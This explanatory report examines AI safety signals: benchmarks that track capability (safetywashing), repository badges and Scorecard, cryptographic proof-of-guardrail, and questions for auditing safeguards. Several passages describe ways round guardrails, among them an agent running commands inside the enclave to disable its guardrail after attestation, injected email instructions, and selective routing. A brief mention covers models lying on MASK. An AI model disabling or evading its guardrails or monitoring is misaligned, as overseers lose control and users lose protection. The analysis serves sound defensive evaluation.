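QuALITY is included as a safety benchmark because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could train a larger model and report its better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, even though the model had only learned more facts. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

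The main results ranged from −0.875, for WMDP's biosecurity questions, to 0.955, for a measure of calibration called the Brier score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. (The 0.955 is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, instead of with the combined capability score. The equivalent figure for image-recognition models was 0.985.)

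The Brier score tracks accuracy because it is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model's answers become more certain and correct. Suppose one model is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. A measure that leaves out this term had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.201.

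Small differences between tests can matter as much as differences between grading rules. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of questions. The correct response to the ambiguous ones is that the text doesn't give the answer, while the unambiguous ones mainly test reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.373 with capability, compared with 0.768 for the unambiguous ones. BBQ's creators included the unambiguous questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had presented results on them as a measure of safety.

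A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, because random scores would also have almost no correlation with capability.

### What later studies found

Desai and colleagues ran a broader check in 2026, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which tested safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. The relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, so more capable models did worse on those tests.

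Their results also support the earlier warning about BBQ. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model.

Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. A benchmark's grading method predicted its results better than its subject did, especially when a language model was the judge. The tests may still be sound, because "bias" covers several problems and a model may have one without the others. But which model ranks first in a dashboard's "bias" category can depend on which test the dashboard's makers picked.

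Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between safety scores and capability can be unstable. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. The metric also mattered, since R-Judge's F1 score still had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge across the 20 models. A published correlation should therefore come with the list of models and the exact metric, and one based on fewer than ten models is very weak evidence.

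Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. MASK, which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, reports something close to this. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computing used in training (a correlation of 0.873), while honesty tended to fall (−0.599). The honesty figure may exaggerate the problem, because under MASK's rules a model with no clear belief can't be counted as lying, and smaller models probably have fewer clear beliefs.

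Outsiders may find it harder to repeat this calculation for new models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on an index of how much AI companies disclose fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in information about computing. The capability score avoids this problem because it needs only test results. Desai and colleagues have published theirs, so the makers of a new benchmark can fairly cheaply run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

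### Does safety that comes from capability count?

A safety property can improve with capability and still be worth having. Suppose Larkspur's developers switch to a stronger language model, and the agent now misreads 5 invoices in a thousand instead of 20, so its users lose less money. Scores on a benchmark that recorded this improvement would probably correlate strongly with capability, but the improvement would be real.

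Ren and colleagues don't dispute this. They are mainly concerned with differential safety progress, which means improving safety by more than general advances in capability would. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, argues that problems closely tied to capability will shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should spend their limited money and computing power on the problems that will remain or get worse.

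They also argue that greater capability can reduce one risk while increasing another. A model that knows more makes fewer factual mistakes but can be more helpful to someone building a weapon, as the WMDP results suggest. Better scores on TruthfulQA therefore don't show that the overall risk has fallen.

The objection and the reply are compatible. A user choosing an agent cares how often it pays the wrong invoice, whatever the reason. But a developer who credits a safety technique with reducing those errors has to show that they wouldn't have fallen anyway as the model improved. Chemical companies in Responsible Care faced the same problem, because their emissions fell while those of non-members were falling too. The correlation test is good at detecting unearned credit, but it can't show whether a particular model is safe enough to use.

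It also can't show why a correlation exists. A reader of the post pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so safety work could produce a high correlation. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the chosen models and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point.

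The researchers even hope to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If they succeed, many good safety benchmarks will correlate strongly with capability. A high correlation is therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to dismiss a benchmark.

Another reader noted that correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If every model scores between 90 and 91 percent, their scores could rank them in exact order of capability, but no company could advertise much progress.

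*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

Testing two copies of the Larkspur agent, one with the ethics engine and one without, would reveal such an effect. If the first blocks 93 percent of harmful tasks and the second blocks 92 percent, the language model is responsible for nearly all of the blocking.

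## Badges and security scorecards on code repositories

Few people will run two copies of an agent before installing it. Most visitors instead glance at the README, where many projects display badges, which are small images with messages such as "build passing" or "coverage 91%". Automated tools also give projects an overall security score. How much visitors can trust these badges and scores depends on how hard they are to fake.

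### When a signal carries information

Economists study this as a problem of signaling, in which one side knows something the other can't easily observe, so the other relies on a visible sign. In economist Michael Spence's classic example, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but they can see a degree. The degree is informative only if less able people find it harder to earn.

A signal separates good projects from bad ones when

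cost of sending it truthfully < benefit of being believed < cost of sending it falsely

Suppose Larkspur's developers would spend up to 20 hours earning a badge that attracts users. If the badge takes two hours to earn for a well-tested project and 100 for an untested one, they will earn it only if Larkspur is already well tested. A badge that reads "made with care" takes a minute to add in either case, so it doesn't help users tell whether the project is well tested.

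Researchers call a badge an assessment signal if a tool computes it from the thing it describes, and a conventional signal if it shows only what the developer states. A badge that looks like an assessment signal may not come from a tool, because a developer can paste in a picture that reads "build passing". A careful visitor therefore clicks on the badge to see whether it leads to real results.

### What badges on npm packages predicted

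In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018), Trockman, Zhou and colleagues tested whether badges match the qualities they advertise. They studied 294,941 packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, and found at least one badge on 46 percent of them. In their survey of 32 maintainers and 57 contributors, 88 percent of maintainers and 53 percent of contributors considered badges in general a sign of quality.

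They compared packages with and without each type of badge, then checked whether the badge added information beyond what visitors could already see, such as a project's stars. For packages with enough history, they also examined the nine months before and after the first badge appeared.

| Badge | Kind of signal | Quality measured | Packages with the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build status or test coverage | Assessment | Has any tests | Odds 18 times as high |
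| Dependency tracking | Assessment | Uses up-to-date versions of other packages | Odds 27% higher |
| Version, license or coding style | Mostly conventional | Uses up-to-date versions of other packages | Odds 12% to 17% higher |
| Chat or support | Mostly conventional | Closes reported issues quickly | Took 30% longer |

(The range in the third row reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which reports 17 percent although its own coefficient implies about 12.)

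The test badges were the most useful. About 94 percent of packages with a quality-assurance badge had tests, compared with 61 percent of all packages. Dependency badges added much less information. Stars, contributor numbers and similar facts explained 17.3 percent of the variation in whether a package was fully up to date, and adding dependency badges raised this to 17.4 percent.

Dependencies became much more up to date around the time a project adopted its first badge of any kind, then gradually fell out of date again, though more slowly in projects with a dependency badge. Trockman and colleagues suspect that developers often add badges during a general cleanup, which would explain why even projects with a license badge tend to have more up-to-date dependencies.

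The result for support badges comes from only 826 packages. Projects with a chat room may also solve easy problems there, leaving the slow ones in the public issue list.

The study's two larger limits are that it couldn't separate a badge's effect from that of the tool behind it, and that it didn't account for the value on the badge, so "coverage 10%" counted the same as "coverage 95%". It supports trusting a computed badge as evidence of what it measures, but a test badge is poor evidence that an agent handles money safely.

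Some signals fail because viewers don't know what they mean. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) studied the achievement badges GitHub gives individual developers. Of 39 people who answered a question about what these badges convey, eight didn't understand some of them. One wrote, "They're supposed to show me some kind of evidence, but I don't know".

### A badge that projects award themselves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, runs a program in which developers earn a Best Practices badge by filling in a public questionnaire about their own project's development practices. The site can fill in some easy answers, such as whether there is a license file, but the developers certify most of the rest.

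The lowest level, "passing", has 67 criteria. Projects must meet every MUST criterion that applies to them. They can leave a SHOULD criterion unmet if they explain why, and a SUGGESTED one unmet without an explanation.

OpenSSF's entry for SafeAI, a tool that scans the code of AI agents for risks such as excessive permissions, shows how the answers vary. SafeAI's owner, Ikarus Career Tech, created the entry at 10:19 on August 18, 2026, and the project had reached "passing" by 12:12. The project may have already had everything in place, so that speed isn't suspicious in itself.

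| What the criterion asks | What the entry offers | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a code analysis tool run before major releases? | A link to the file that runs one | The file and its results |
| Does the project fix critical vulnerabilities quickly? | A description of its policy | Little, without searching past fixes |
| Has it fixed known vulnerabilities within 60 days? | A statement that none are overdue, with a link to GitHub's alerts | Little, because GitHub normally shows these alerts only to people who manage the project |
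| Is there evidence that recent major features came with tests? | No visible justification | Nothing, without reading the change history |
| Does the software use only published cryptography? | A description of secure downloads | Nothing, because the answer is about something else |

A second cryptography answer doesn't address its question. Both mistakes are probably harmless, because later answers explain that SafeAI doesn't encrypt anything. But the mistakes show that a project can pass without anyone checking that its answers fit the questions.

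The questionnaire still has some value. Filling it in may prompt a developer to write a missing security policy. The answers are also public, unlike the progress reports that chemical companies sent to their trade association under Responsible Care, so a false answer could embarrass its author if somebody reads it. OpenSSF also states that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects or vulnerabilities.

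### How Scorecard calculates a score

OpenSSF's other tool, Scorecard, inspects a project's repository automatically, without input from developers. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), the foundation launched it in November 2020, and at the time of that study it had 18 checks, each scored from 0 to 10. OpenSSF runs Scorecard every week on the million open-source projects it considers most critical, judged by how many others depend on them, and publishes the results.

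The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

Scorecard weights each check by its risk level, with 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. It leaves out checks that give no clear result. Suppose only three checks apply to Larkspur. It scores 0 for code review (high risk), 10 for having a security policy (medium) and 10 for having a license (low). Its overall score is (0 + 50 + 25) / 15 = 5 out of 10, all from two text files, even though nobody reviews its code.

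Scorecard helps assess a repository's security, but many of its checks test only whether something is present. The security policy check looks for a file called SECURITY.md. Another check looks for a tool that proposes updates to outdated dependencies, but doesn't check whether anyone accepts the updates.

The checks can also score a project too high or too low. Earlier versions gave projects with no automated workflows full marks for avoiding dangerous ones, a flaw that the checks' maintainers have since corrected. In one large dataset, 99 percent of packages failed the check for a Best Practices badge. Their maintainers hadn't enrolled in the badge program, but some may have followed the same practices anyway.

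### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard results with public vulnerability reports for 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the Python equivalent. Each additional point on the overall score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, whereas Zahan and colleagues had expected fewer. The relationship was weak, since the score explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

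Good practices probably don't create flaws. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study couldn't show whether high-scoring packages were more likely to have none. The packages were also popular, with an average of 72 million downloads over 12 months, and popular packages tend to attract both careful maintainers and people who look for flaws. In addition, the researchers counted vulnerabilities from a package's whole lifetime, while Scorecard measured recent practice. A project that tightened its procedures after a bad year would have had both a high score and a long list of old flaws.

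The deeper problem is that reports don't count flaws directly:

reported vulnerabilities = existing vulnerabilities × share that people find and report

A safer project can have more reported vulnerabilities than a less safe one if its users report a larger share of its flaws. Suppose one project has 10 flaws and its many users report 80 percent of them, while another has 40 flaws and its few users report 5 percent. The first has eight reported vulnerabilities and the second has two. People may report only a tiny share of a project's flaws. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the standard public list contained 11.

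Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, used a better design. They studied 146,951 npm packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in a package's dependencies, and adjusted for age, size, popularity, number of dependencies and developer activity. This time, packages with higher scores tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities and faster routine updates.

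The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Zahan and Williams interpret their main estimate, a coefficient of −1.4, as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but in a model of this type it would normally mean about 75 percent fewer. Part of the association may also be automatic, because they describe the overall score as an average of all 18 checks, and one check lowers the score of any project with unfixed vulnerabilities.

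Analyzing the checks individually avoids that circularity. Projects that did better on most of the leading checks tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities, but those that did better on code review tended to have more, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. Projects with a license also tended to have fewer vulnerabilities. A license can't prevent a security flaw, so having one is probably a sign that the developers are careful in general. Much of the overall score could also reflect that general care.

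The evidence on repair times is less settled. When Zahan and Williams matched similar projects, those with above-average scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Only 15 percent of packages had data for this comparison. An August 2025 revision of the study's summary instead associates good practices with faster fixes.

A high score is therefore modest evidence that a project is well run. It is also unusual, since about 90 percent of the npm projects scored 3.6 or less. But a user can't tell from the score how many flaws remain.

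### What these tools don't examine in AI projects

Larkspur could earn a passing badge and a good Scorecard result without ever connecting its ethics engine. The criteria for both don't cover whether a guardrail reviews every action, how many harmful actions it stops, or whether instructions hidden in an email can redirect the agent. Scorecard does check for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. But fuzzing mostly finds crashes, and an email can trick an agent into paying a fraudster without causing one.

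The Best Practices questionnaire comes closest when it asks whether a main developer knows how to design secure software. Its list of principles includes denying access by default, checking every access in a way that nobody can bypass, and preferring allowlists to blocklists. Denying access by default would have prevented the fail-open fault in Gemini CLI's policy enforcer, and checking every access would have made Skyvern run its clicks through its policy engine. But the criterion concerns what the developer knows, and a developer can know a principle without applying it everywhere.

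SafeAI's own entry has the same limit. No criterion covers what share of risky agents the scanner catches or how often it raises a false alarm, which are the main things its users need to know. OpenSSF designed the badge for ordinary software, where its criteria make sense, and ordinary flaws matter in AI projects too. But a hurried visitor may see the name SafeAI next to the word "passing" and assume that someone has tested how well the scanner detects unsafe AI. Visitors could make a similar mistake when they see an "ok" beside a scanned model file.

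The value of a badge on an AI research paper depends on what was checked. Some conferences award badges to papers whose authors share their code and data. An "Available" badge means the materials are in a stable public place, while a "Functional" badge means reviewers ran them. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found badges on 63 papers, about 10 percent of those it examined. Some of the earlier papers with badges still had many faults that would make their results hard to reproduce, which suggests that early badges were given mainly for sharing materials. This is only a hint, because very few early papers had badges.

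### When a coding model can produce the signals

Tests, security policies and documentation used to take time to produce, so having them was some evidence that a developer was careful. A coding model can now write all three in minutes. This saves time for all developers, but it saves careless ones more because they had more left to do.

Suppose half of all projects are careful. At first, 80 percent of careful projects and 10 percent of careless ones have a badge for a thorough test suite. A visitor who sees the badge can be 89 percent sure that the project is careful (0.8 / 0.9). If coding models raise these shares to 95 and 80 percent, the figure drops to 54 percent (0.95 / 1.75), close to the 50 percent chance that any project is careful. The badge may still be accurate in every case, since all the projects that display it have tests.

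The tests themselves may be weak. A coverage badge shows how much of the code runs during testing, but a test can run the ethics engine on a fraudulent payment and pass no matter what the engine decides. Trockman and colleagues warned in 2018 that coverage badges might encourage people to write tests only to raise the percentage. A developer who asks a coding model for "100 percent coverage" may get tests that run every line but check little, without intending to mislead anyone.

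Signs of human activity can also be faked. Scorecard's maintenance check looks at recent changes and replies to issues, and an agent can produce both every day. One of its code review tests is whether different accounts wrote and accepted a change, so a developer with two accounts might pass. Faking a project's history doesn't require AI. Zahan and colleagues mention a 2022 warning from the security company Checkmarx that attackers could forge the records of code changes to make a project look older, or make respected developers appear to have worked on it.

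Coding models may make the average project safer even as its badges become less informative. Many volunteer projects lack safeguards because nobody has time to build them, and a model can help a sincere maintainer write useful tests or connect a neglected check.

Visitors can put more weight on signals that remain hard to fake. A year of prompt replies to security reports from unrelated researchers is hard to stage, whereas any project can easily add a file that promises a reply within 72 hours. Results on attacks that the developers haven't seen are harder to fake than a large test suite, as long as someone else chooses and runs the attacks. For SafeAI, an outside test on a hundred unfamiliar agents, half of them with known risks, would be better evidence of how well it works than its 67 answers.

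## Cryptographic proof that a guardrail ran

Cryptography can make some safety claims very hard to fake. Suppose Larkspur's developers run the agent on a server and customers use it through a chat app. The code is still public, but customers can't see which program the server runs. The developers could connect the ethics engine in the public copy but leave it out on the server to save money, and customers couldn't tell by reading the repository.

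*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) proposes a way for developers to prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran before an agent gave a particular answer. Six of the seven researchers work at Sahara AI, which develops technology for AI agents.

Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, illustrates the problem with a fictional investment assistant. The assistant's labels include "Safety-first AI" and "Fact-checked responses", but its owner has switched off the fact-checking and secretly told it to promote the company's stock. The owner could let outsiders inspect the whole agent, but developers often regard their prompts as trade secrets.

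### How the proof works

The system depends on hashes and protected hardware. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file or text. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Because nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, a hash can identify a program.

Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, runs a program in an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system can't read or alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. The developer can't forge this statement because they don't have the signing key.

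A proof takes six steps:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public "wrapper" program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its requests to use tools.
2. The protected hardware loads the wrapper and records its hash.
3. The developer loads the private agent. The recorded hash doesn't cover the agent, so its prompts stay secret.
4. A user sends a message, and the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail.
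5. The wrapper calculates a hash of the message and the response, and the hardware signs it together with the wrapper's hash.
6. The user checks the signature and compares both hashes with ones calculated independently.

The signed statement contains two values:

m = Hash(wrapper program)

d = Hash(message, response)

If the developer deletes a line of the guardrail, m no longer matches the public code, and if they edit the response afterward, d no longer matches what the user received. When both match and the signature is valid, the public wrapper must have produced that response, and anyone can read its code to confirm that it applies the guardrail first.

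### The OpenClaw trial

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages for its owner. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of protected hardware, with GPT-5.1 as the language model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's open classifier, and Loki, which looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

They changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time. This is good evidence that they implemented the cryptography correctly, but in these trials they did not try to get a harmful answer past a working guardrail.

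Jin and colleagues report that the system increased response times by 34 percent on average. That matches the average for the content-safety test alone, where the guardrail took 30 percent longer and the agent's response took 38 percent longer. In the fact-checking test, the increases were 28 and 25 percent. Producing the signed statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

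The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The protected area has to hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory, which requires a larger machine. The cost would rise much less for a developer who already rents a large server.

The researchers also put the agent on Telegram, where users could ask it for proof. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. The agent advises against it and adds a summary that includes "tee_verified: true". Any chatbot can write those words, so a user who wants proof has to request the full signed document with a special command.

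The same example shows why users need to check the response as well as the signature. The agent tells the user that its exact response was signed, but the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole" and the answer in the chat begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000". The published example may combine two runs, or the wording may have changed because the demo has the model write out its answer for signing before it replies.

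The demo also leaves the user's message out of the signed hash, although the full design includes it. Someone could therefore show a genuine signed "No" as the answer to a different question.

Users also have to know which hash to compare. The project page tells them to check PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the application, while PCR1 covers the operating system's core and startup files. A cautious user would check both, since a developer might alter the startup files without changing PCR2. If the values are all zeros, the program ran in debug mode and the document is useless as proof.

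### A guardrail can run and still miss

The trial also measured how well the guardrails worked. On messages from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe messages (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.59). Any of these decisions, including the wrong ones, could come with a valid proof.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the flagged messages would probably be harmless than in the test, where the published rates imply that about 23 percent of messages were unsafe. The guardrail wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe messages in the test. If a service received 10,000 messages, of which 100 were unsafe, a guardrail with the same error rates would correctly flag 54 messages and wrongly flag 1,089, so about 95 percent of its warnings would be false alarms.

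Loki caught 81 percent of the non-factual answers but also rejected 39 percent of the factual ones.

Llama Guard 3 also did poorly in other tests, though its scores differed. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 guardrail models, including one of their own. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.30, the third lowest, and the best model scored 0.61. Jin and colleagues' figures give Llama Guard 3 an F1 score of 0.56 on the same dataset. The mix of messages could explain the whole difference. With the same error rates, the F1 score would be about 0.30 if 5 percent of the messages were unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) also describes ToxicChat's original labels as noisy, so they may have affected the scores too.

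*RealGuard* (2026) reports higher F1 scores for Llama Guard 3, 69 percent on users' requests and 65 percent on models' responses. Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3, and every other guardrail in the comparison scored between 74 and 84 percent on both. *TRACE* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3's precision was considerably higher than its recall, so its main weakness there was missing unsafe content.

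Developers could use the same method of proof with a better model than Llama Guard 3, or with a much worse one. If Larkspur's developers put the twenty-word ethics engine in a wrapper, customers could verify that it had reviewed a fraudulent payment that still went through. The proof narrows the policy-practice gap, because customers can check that the promised review took place, but it doesn't narrow the means-ends gap.

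A dishonest developer can also test private prompts against the public guardrail until the agent produces misleading answers that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They write that the system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

Sahara AI's announcement, *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, describes this remaining problem as much narrower and harder to exploit than skipping the guardrail. That is doubtful for Llama Guard 3. Nearly half of the unsafe messages in a test got past it without any special effort, so a dishonest developer may not need a clever attack.

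### What users still have to trust

The proof replaces trust in the developer's word with trust in several other things.

| What the user relies on | What the signed hashes cover | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper and guardrail | All of their code | A flaw lets the agent bypass the guardrail |
| Private agent | Only the response it gave | Its prompts steer it toward harmful answers that pass |
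| Outside model services | Only the code that contacts them | A service runs a different model from the one requested |
| Cloud provider | Nothing, since it supplies the signature | It records the wrong hash or loses control of the signing key |

The wrapper needs particular care because OpenClaw can run commands. An agent that could run any command inside the protected area might disable the guardrail after the hardware had recorded the hash. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that such a hash covers the initial software and configuration, so the hash would still look correct after the guardrail was disabled. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to prompts, which can't run as code. Users would also have to read the wrapper to learn whether it fails open.

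Even a well-written wrapper can't control the models it calls. In the trial, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1 both ran on services outside the protected hardware, with Llama Guard 3 on OpenRouter. The signed hash showed that the wrapper contained the code to request Llama Guard 3, but not which model answered. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the right company's server, but this doesn't identify the model either.

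This kind of substitution does happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that many of those it audited supplied a different model from the one they advertised. This finding doesn't implicate OpenRouter. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposes that model services use protected hardware too. That would help only if the services adopted it.

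*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that, as of May 2026, none offered attestation through their standard model services. It attributes this mainly to the companies' product decisions, since the basic technology already exists. A certificate that ties each answer to a specific model and input would need more research.

The hardware can fail as well. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack on protected hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), by contrast, classes physical attacks as outside what the hardware is designed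 to stop, so users have to judge separately who controls the machine.

This matters most when the developer owns the server, because the person making the safety claim can then open the machine. A developer who rents from Amazon normally can't, so the developer's customers have to trust Amazon instead. That is reasonable for most people, since Amazon has little to gain from hiding one developer's missing guardrail.

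### Whether the proof could become another badge

In Sahara AI's illustration, the investment assistant's answer ends with a label, "Guardrail attested", that users can click to verify. The label is better than a pasted "Safety-first AI" badge because evidence supports it. But few customers will calculate hashes before reading an answer. If they get the expected hash from the developer instead of building the program from its source code, they must also trust that the developer published the matching code.

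Each proof covers one response, so a dishonest developer could run two copies of an agent, sending people who ask for proof to the guarded copy and everyone else to the unguarded one. Sahara AI's claim that the system eliminates skipped, weakened and nonexistent guardrails holds only for answers whose proof somebody checks.

The announcement's full title is "Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe. Now You Can Verify It." A hurried reader would take this to mean that users can verify an agent's safety. Further down, the company clearly explains that they can't, and warns that believing otherwise would create "false confidence". The warning is accurate and prominent enough to give no reason to suspect deception, but more people will see the title than the warning.

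A more informative label would be "Llama Guard 3 checked this answer. In one test, it missed 46 percent of unsafe messages." Developers may be reluctant to display that. They also pay for the protected server whichever guardrail they use, so the cost of the proof gives them no reason to choose a better one. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. They acknowledge that most casual users would have to rely on the community's judgment. Someone would need to keep the list of accepted guardrails current, because a guardrail can become outdated while its proofs remain valid.

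### Adoption and related systems

Proof-of-guardrail is still at an early stage. Jin's *ClawGuard* describes the open-source version as a research prototype and "not a finished production system". Planned work includes stronger limits on what the agent can execute.

Companies already sell attestation for other purposes. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that lets customers confirm, before they send any data, that a deployment uses genuine protected hardware and runs the expected code. This is useful for a business worried about confidentiality, but it doesn't show how well any guardrail works.

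Jin and colleagues compare their system with "attestable audits", a 2025 proposal for proving that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular safety audit. If the audit is good, such a proof is better evidence of effectiveness than proof that a guardrail ran, but developers have to rerun the audit when the model changes.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a more complete system for regulators examining an agent before its release. A model first plans which tools the agent should use for a task. A monitor then compares each action with the plan and blocks anything that doesn't match. The system records every action and decision in a linked series of hashes, so a regulator can detect a missing or altered entry. The models, including the one that judges compliance with privacy law, run inside protected hardware, and the record contains hashes of their parameters. This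 closes the gap that OpenRouter left in the OpenClaw trial.

Duddu and colleagues also report that the privacy judge blocked 82 to 100 percent of violations, depending on which model ran the agent, and allowed 90 to 96 percent of legitimate disclosures. Fixed rules for tool use and for stopping the agent made no errors. In one test of operating system commands, the monitor alone prevented 74 percent of violations, because it couldn't detect what happened inside a tool. Adding a sandbox raised this to 100 percent.

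The checks and signatures added less than 1 percent to running time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 34 percent in the OpenClaw trial, because Duddu and colleagues measured only what KNOX adds to a system already running on protected hardware. They cite earlier benchmarks in which the overhead of the hardware itself was below 7 percent.

KNOX has been tested only in simulation, with tools that returned placeholder answers instead of sending real emails or payments. Its threat model also assumes that attackers can manipulate only the outside material an agent reads, and that the agent's models come from trusted public sources. KNOX therefore offers less assurance against a developer who deliberately builds a misleading agent, as in Sahara AI's example of a fictional investment assistant.

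## How to test whether a safeguard is real

A cryptographic proof can show that a guardrail ran, but only a few of the problems described so far came from a check that didn't run.

| Case | Claim | What researchers checked | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Members keep reducing waste and releases | Emissions, weighted by toxicity | Probably means-ends, at least in later years | Comparison with non-members |
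| Stable Diffusion filter | A "safety checker" screens pictures | Which subjects it blocks | Means-ends for violence, which it ignores | Matching stored numbers to words |
| Hugging Face's scan | A model file is "ok" | Malicious files among 105,000 models | Means-ends against careful attackers | Running the models and watching them |
| Gemini CLI's policy enforcer | Extra protection against unintended actions | What it returns after an error | Means-ends when the check breaks | Reading all six return points |
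| CodeWhale | The model's code runs "sandboxed" | Whether there is a sandbox | Policy-practice | Tracing a reply through the code |
| Model cards | The card covers risks and limits | Whether those sections exist and are original | Policy-practice in most cards | Counting sections and matching copied text |
| Safety benchmarks | A higher score means a safer model | Correlation with general capability | Means-ends for about half the benchmarks | Ranking the same models both ways |
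| Repository badges and scores | The project follows good security practice | Open vulnerabilities | Modest for ordinary flaws, but the criteria don't cover guardrails | Vulnerability records and the criteria themselves |
| Proof-of-guardrail | A named guardrail checked this answer | The guardrail's accuracy | Means-ends | Messages with known labels |

Outsiders found nearly all of these gaps using material that anyone could get, such as emissions records, source code or model files.

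### Eight questions, in order

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers irrelevant. For example, if the program never calls a guardrail, the guardrail's accuracy doesn't matter.

| Question | Evidence to look for | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| What harm is it for, and whose conduct? | A named harm, and whether the threat is accidents, careless users or attackers | Broad words such as "unsafe" or "responsible" |
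| Is it called, and does its verdict count? | The running program stops a harmless test action | Tests that call the module directly |
| Does it cover every route to the same action? | A list of routes, with a test of each | A demonstration on the main route |
| What happens when it fails? | A documented default, and a test with the check disconnected | A reassuring label such as "fail-safe" |
| Is the rule enforced, or only requested of the model? | Code that rejects the action, or a permission the agent doesn't have | A firmly worded prompt |
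| Are its misses and false alarms published? | Both rates, with a description of the test | A block rate on attacks the developers already knew |
| Has an outsider tested it? | A report from someone who chose the attacks and was free to publish | A paid test that gives only favorable comparisons |
| Has it ever blocked a release or changed the code? | A delayed release, or a fix linked to a finding | A log of "blocked threats" that nobody checked |

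The safeguard's purpose comes first because it determines which tests are fair. Suppose Larkspur's developers write that the ethics engine "prevents harm". An auditor could fault it for failing to detect instructions hidden in an email, and the developers could reply that they only meant to catch the model's own mistakes. If they had written "catches accidental payments to the wrong supplier", both sides would know what to test.

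### Testing the connection

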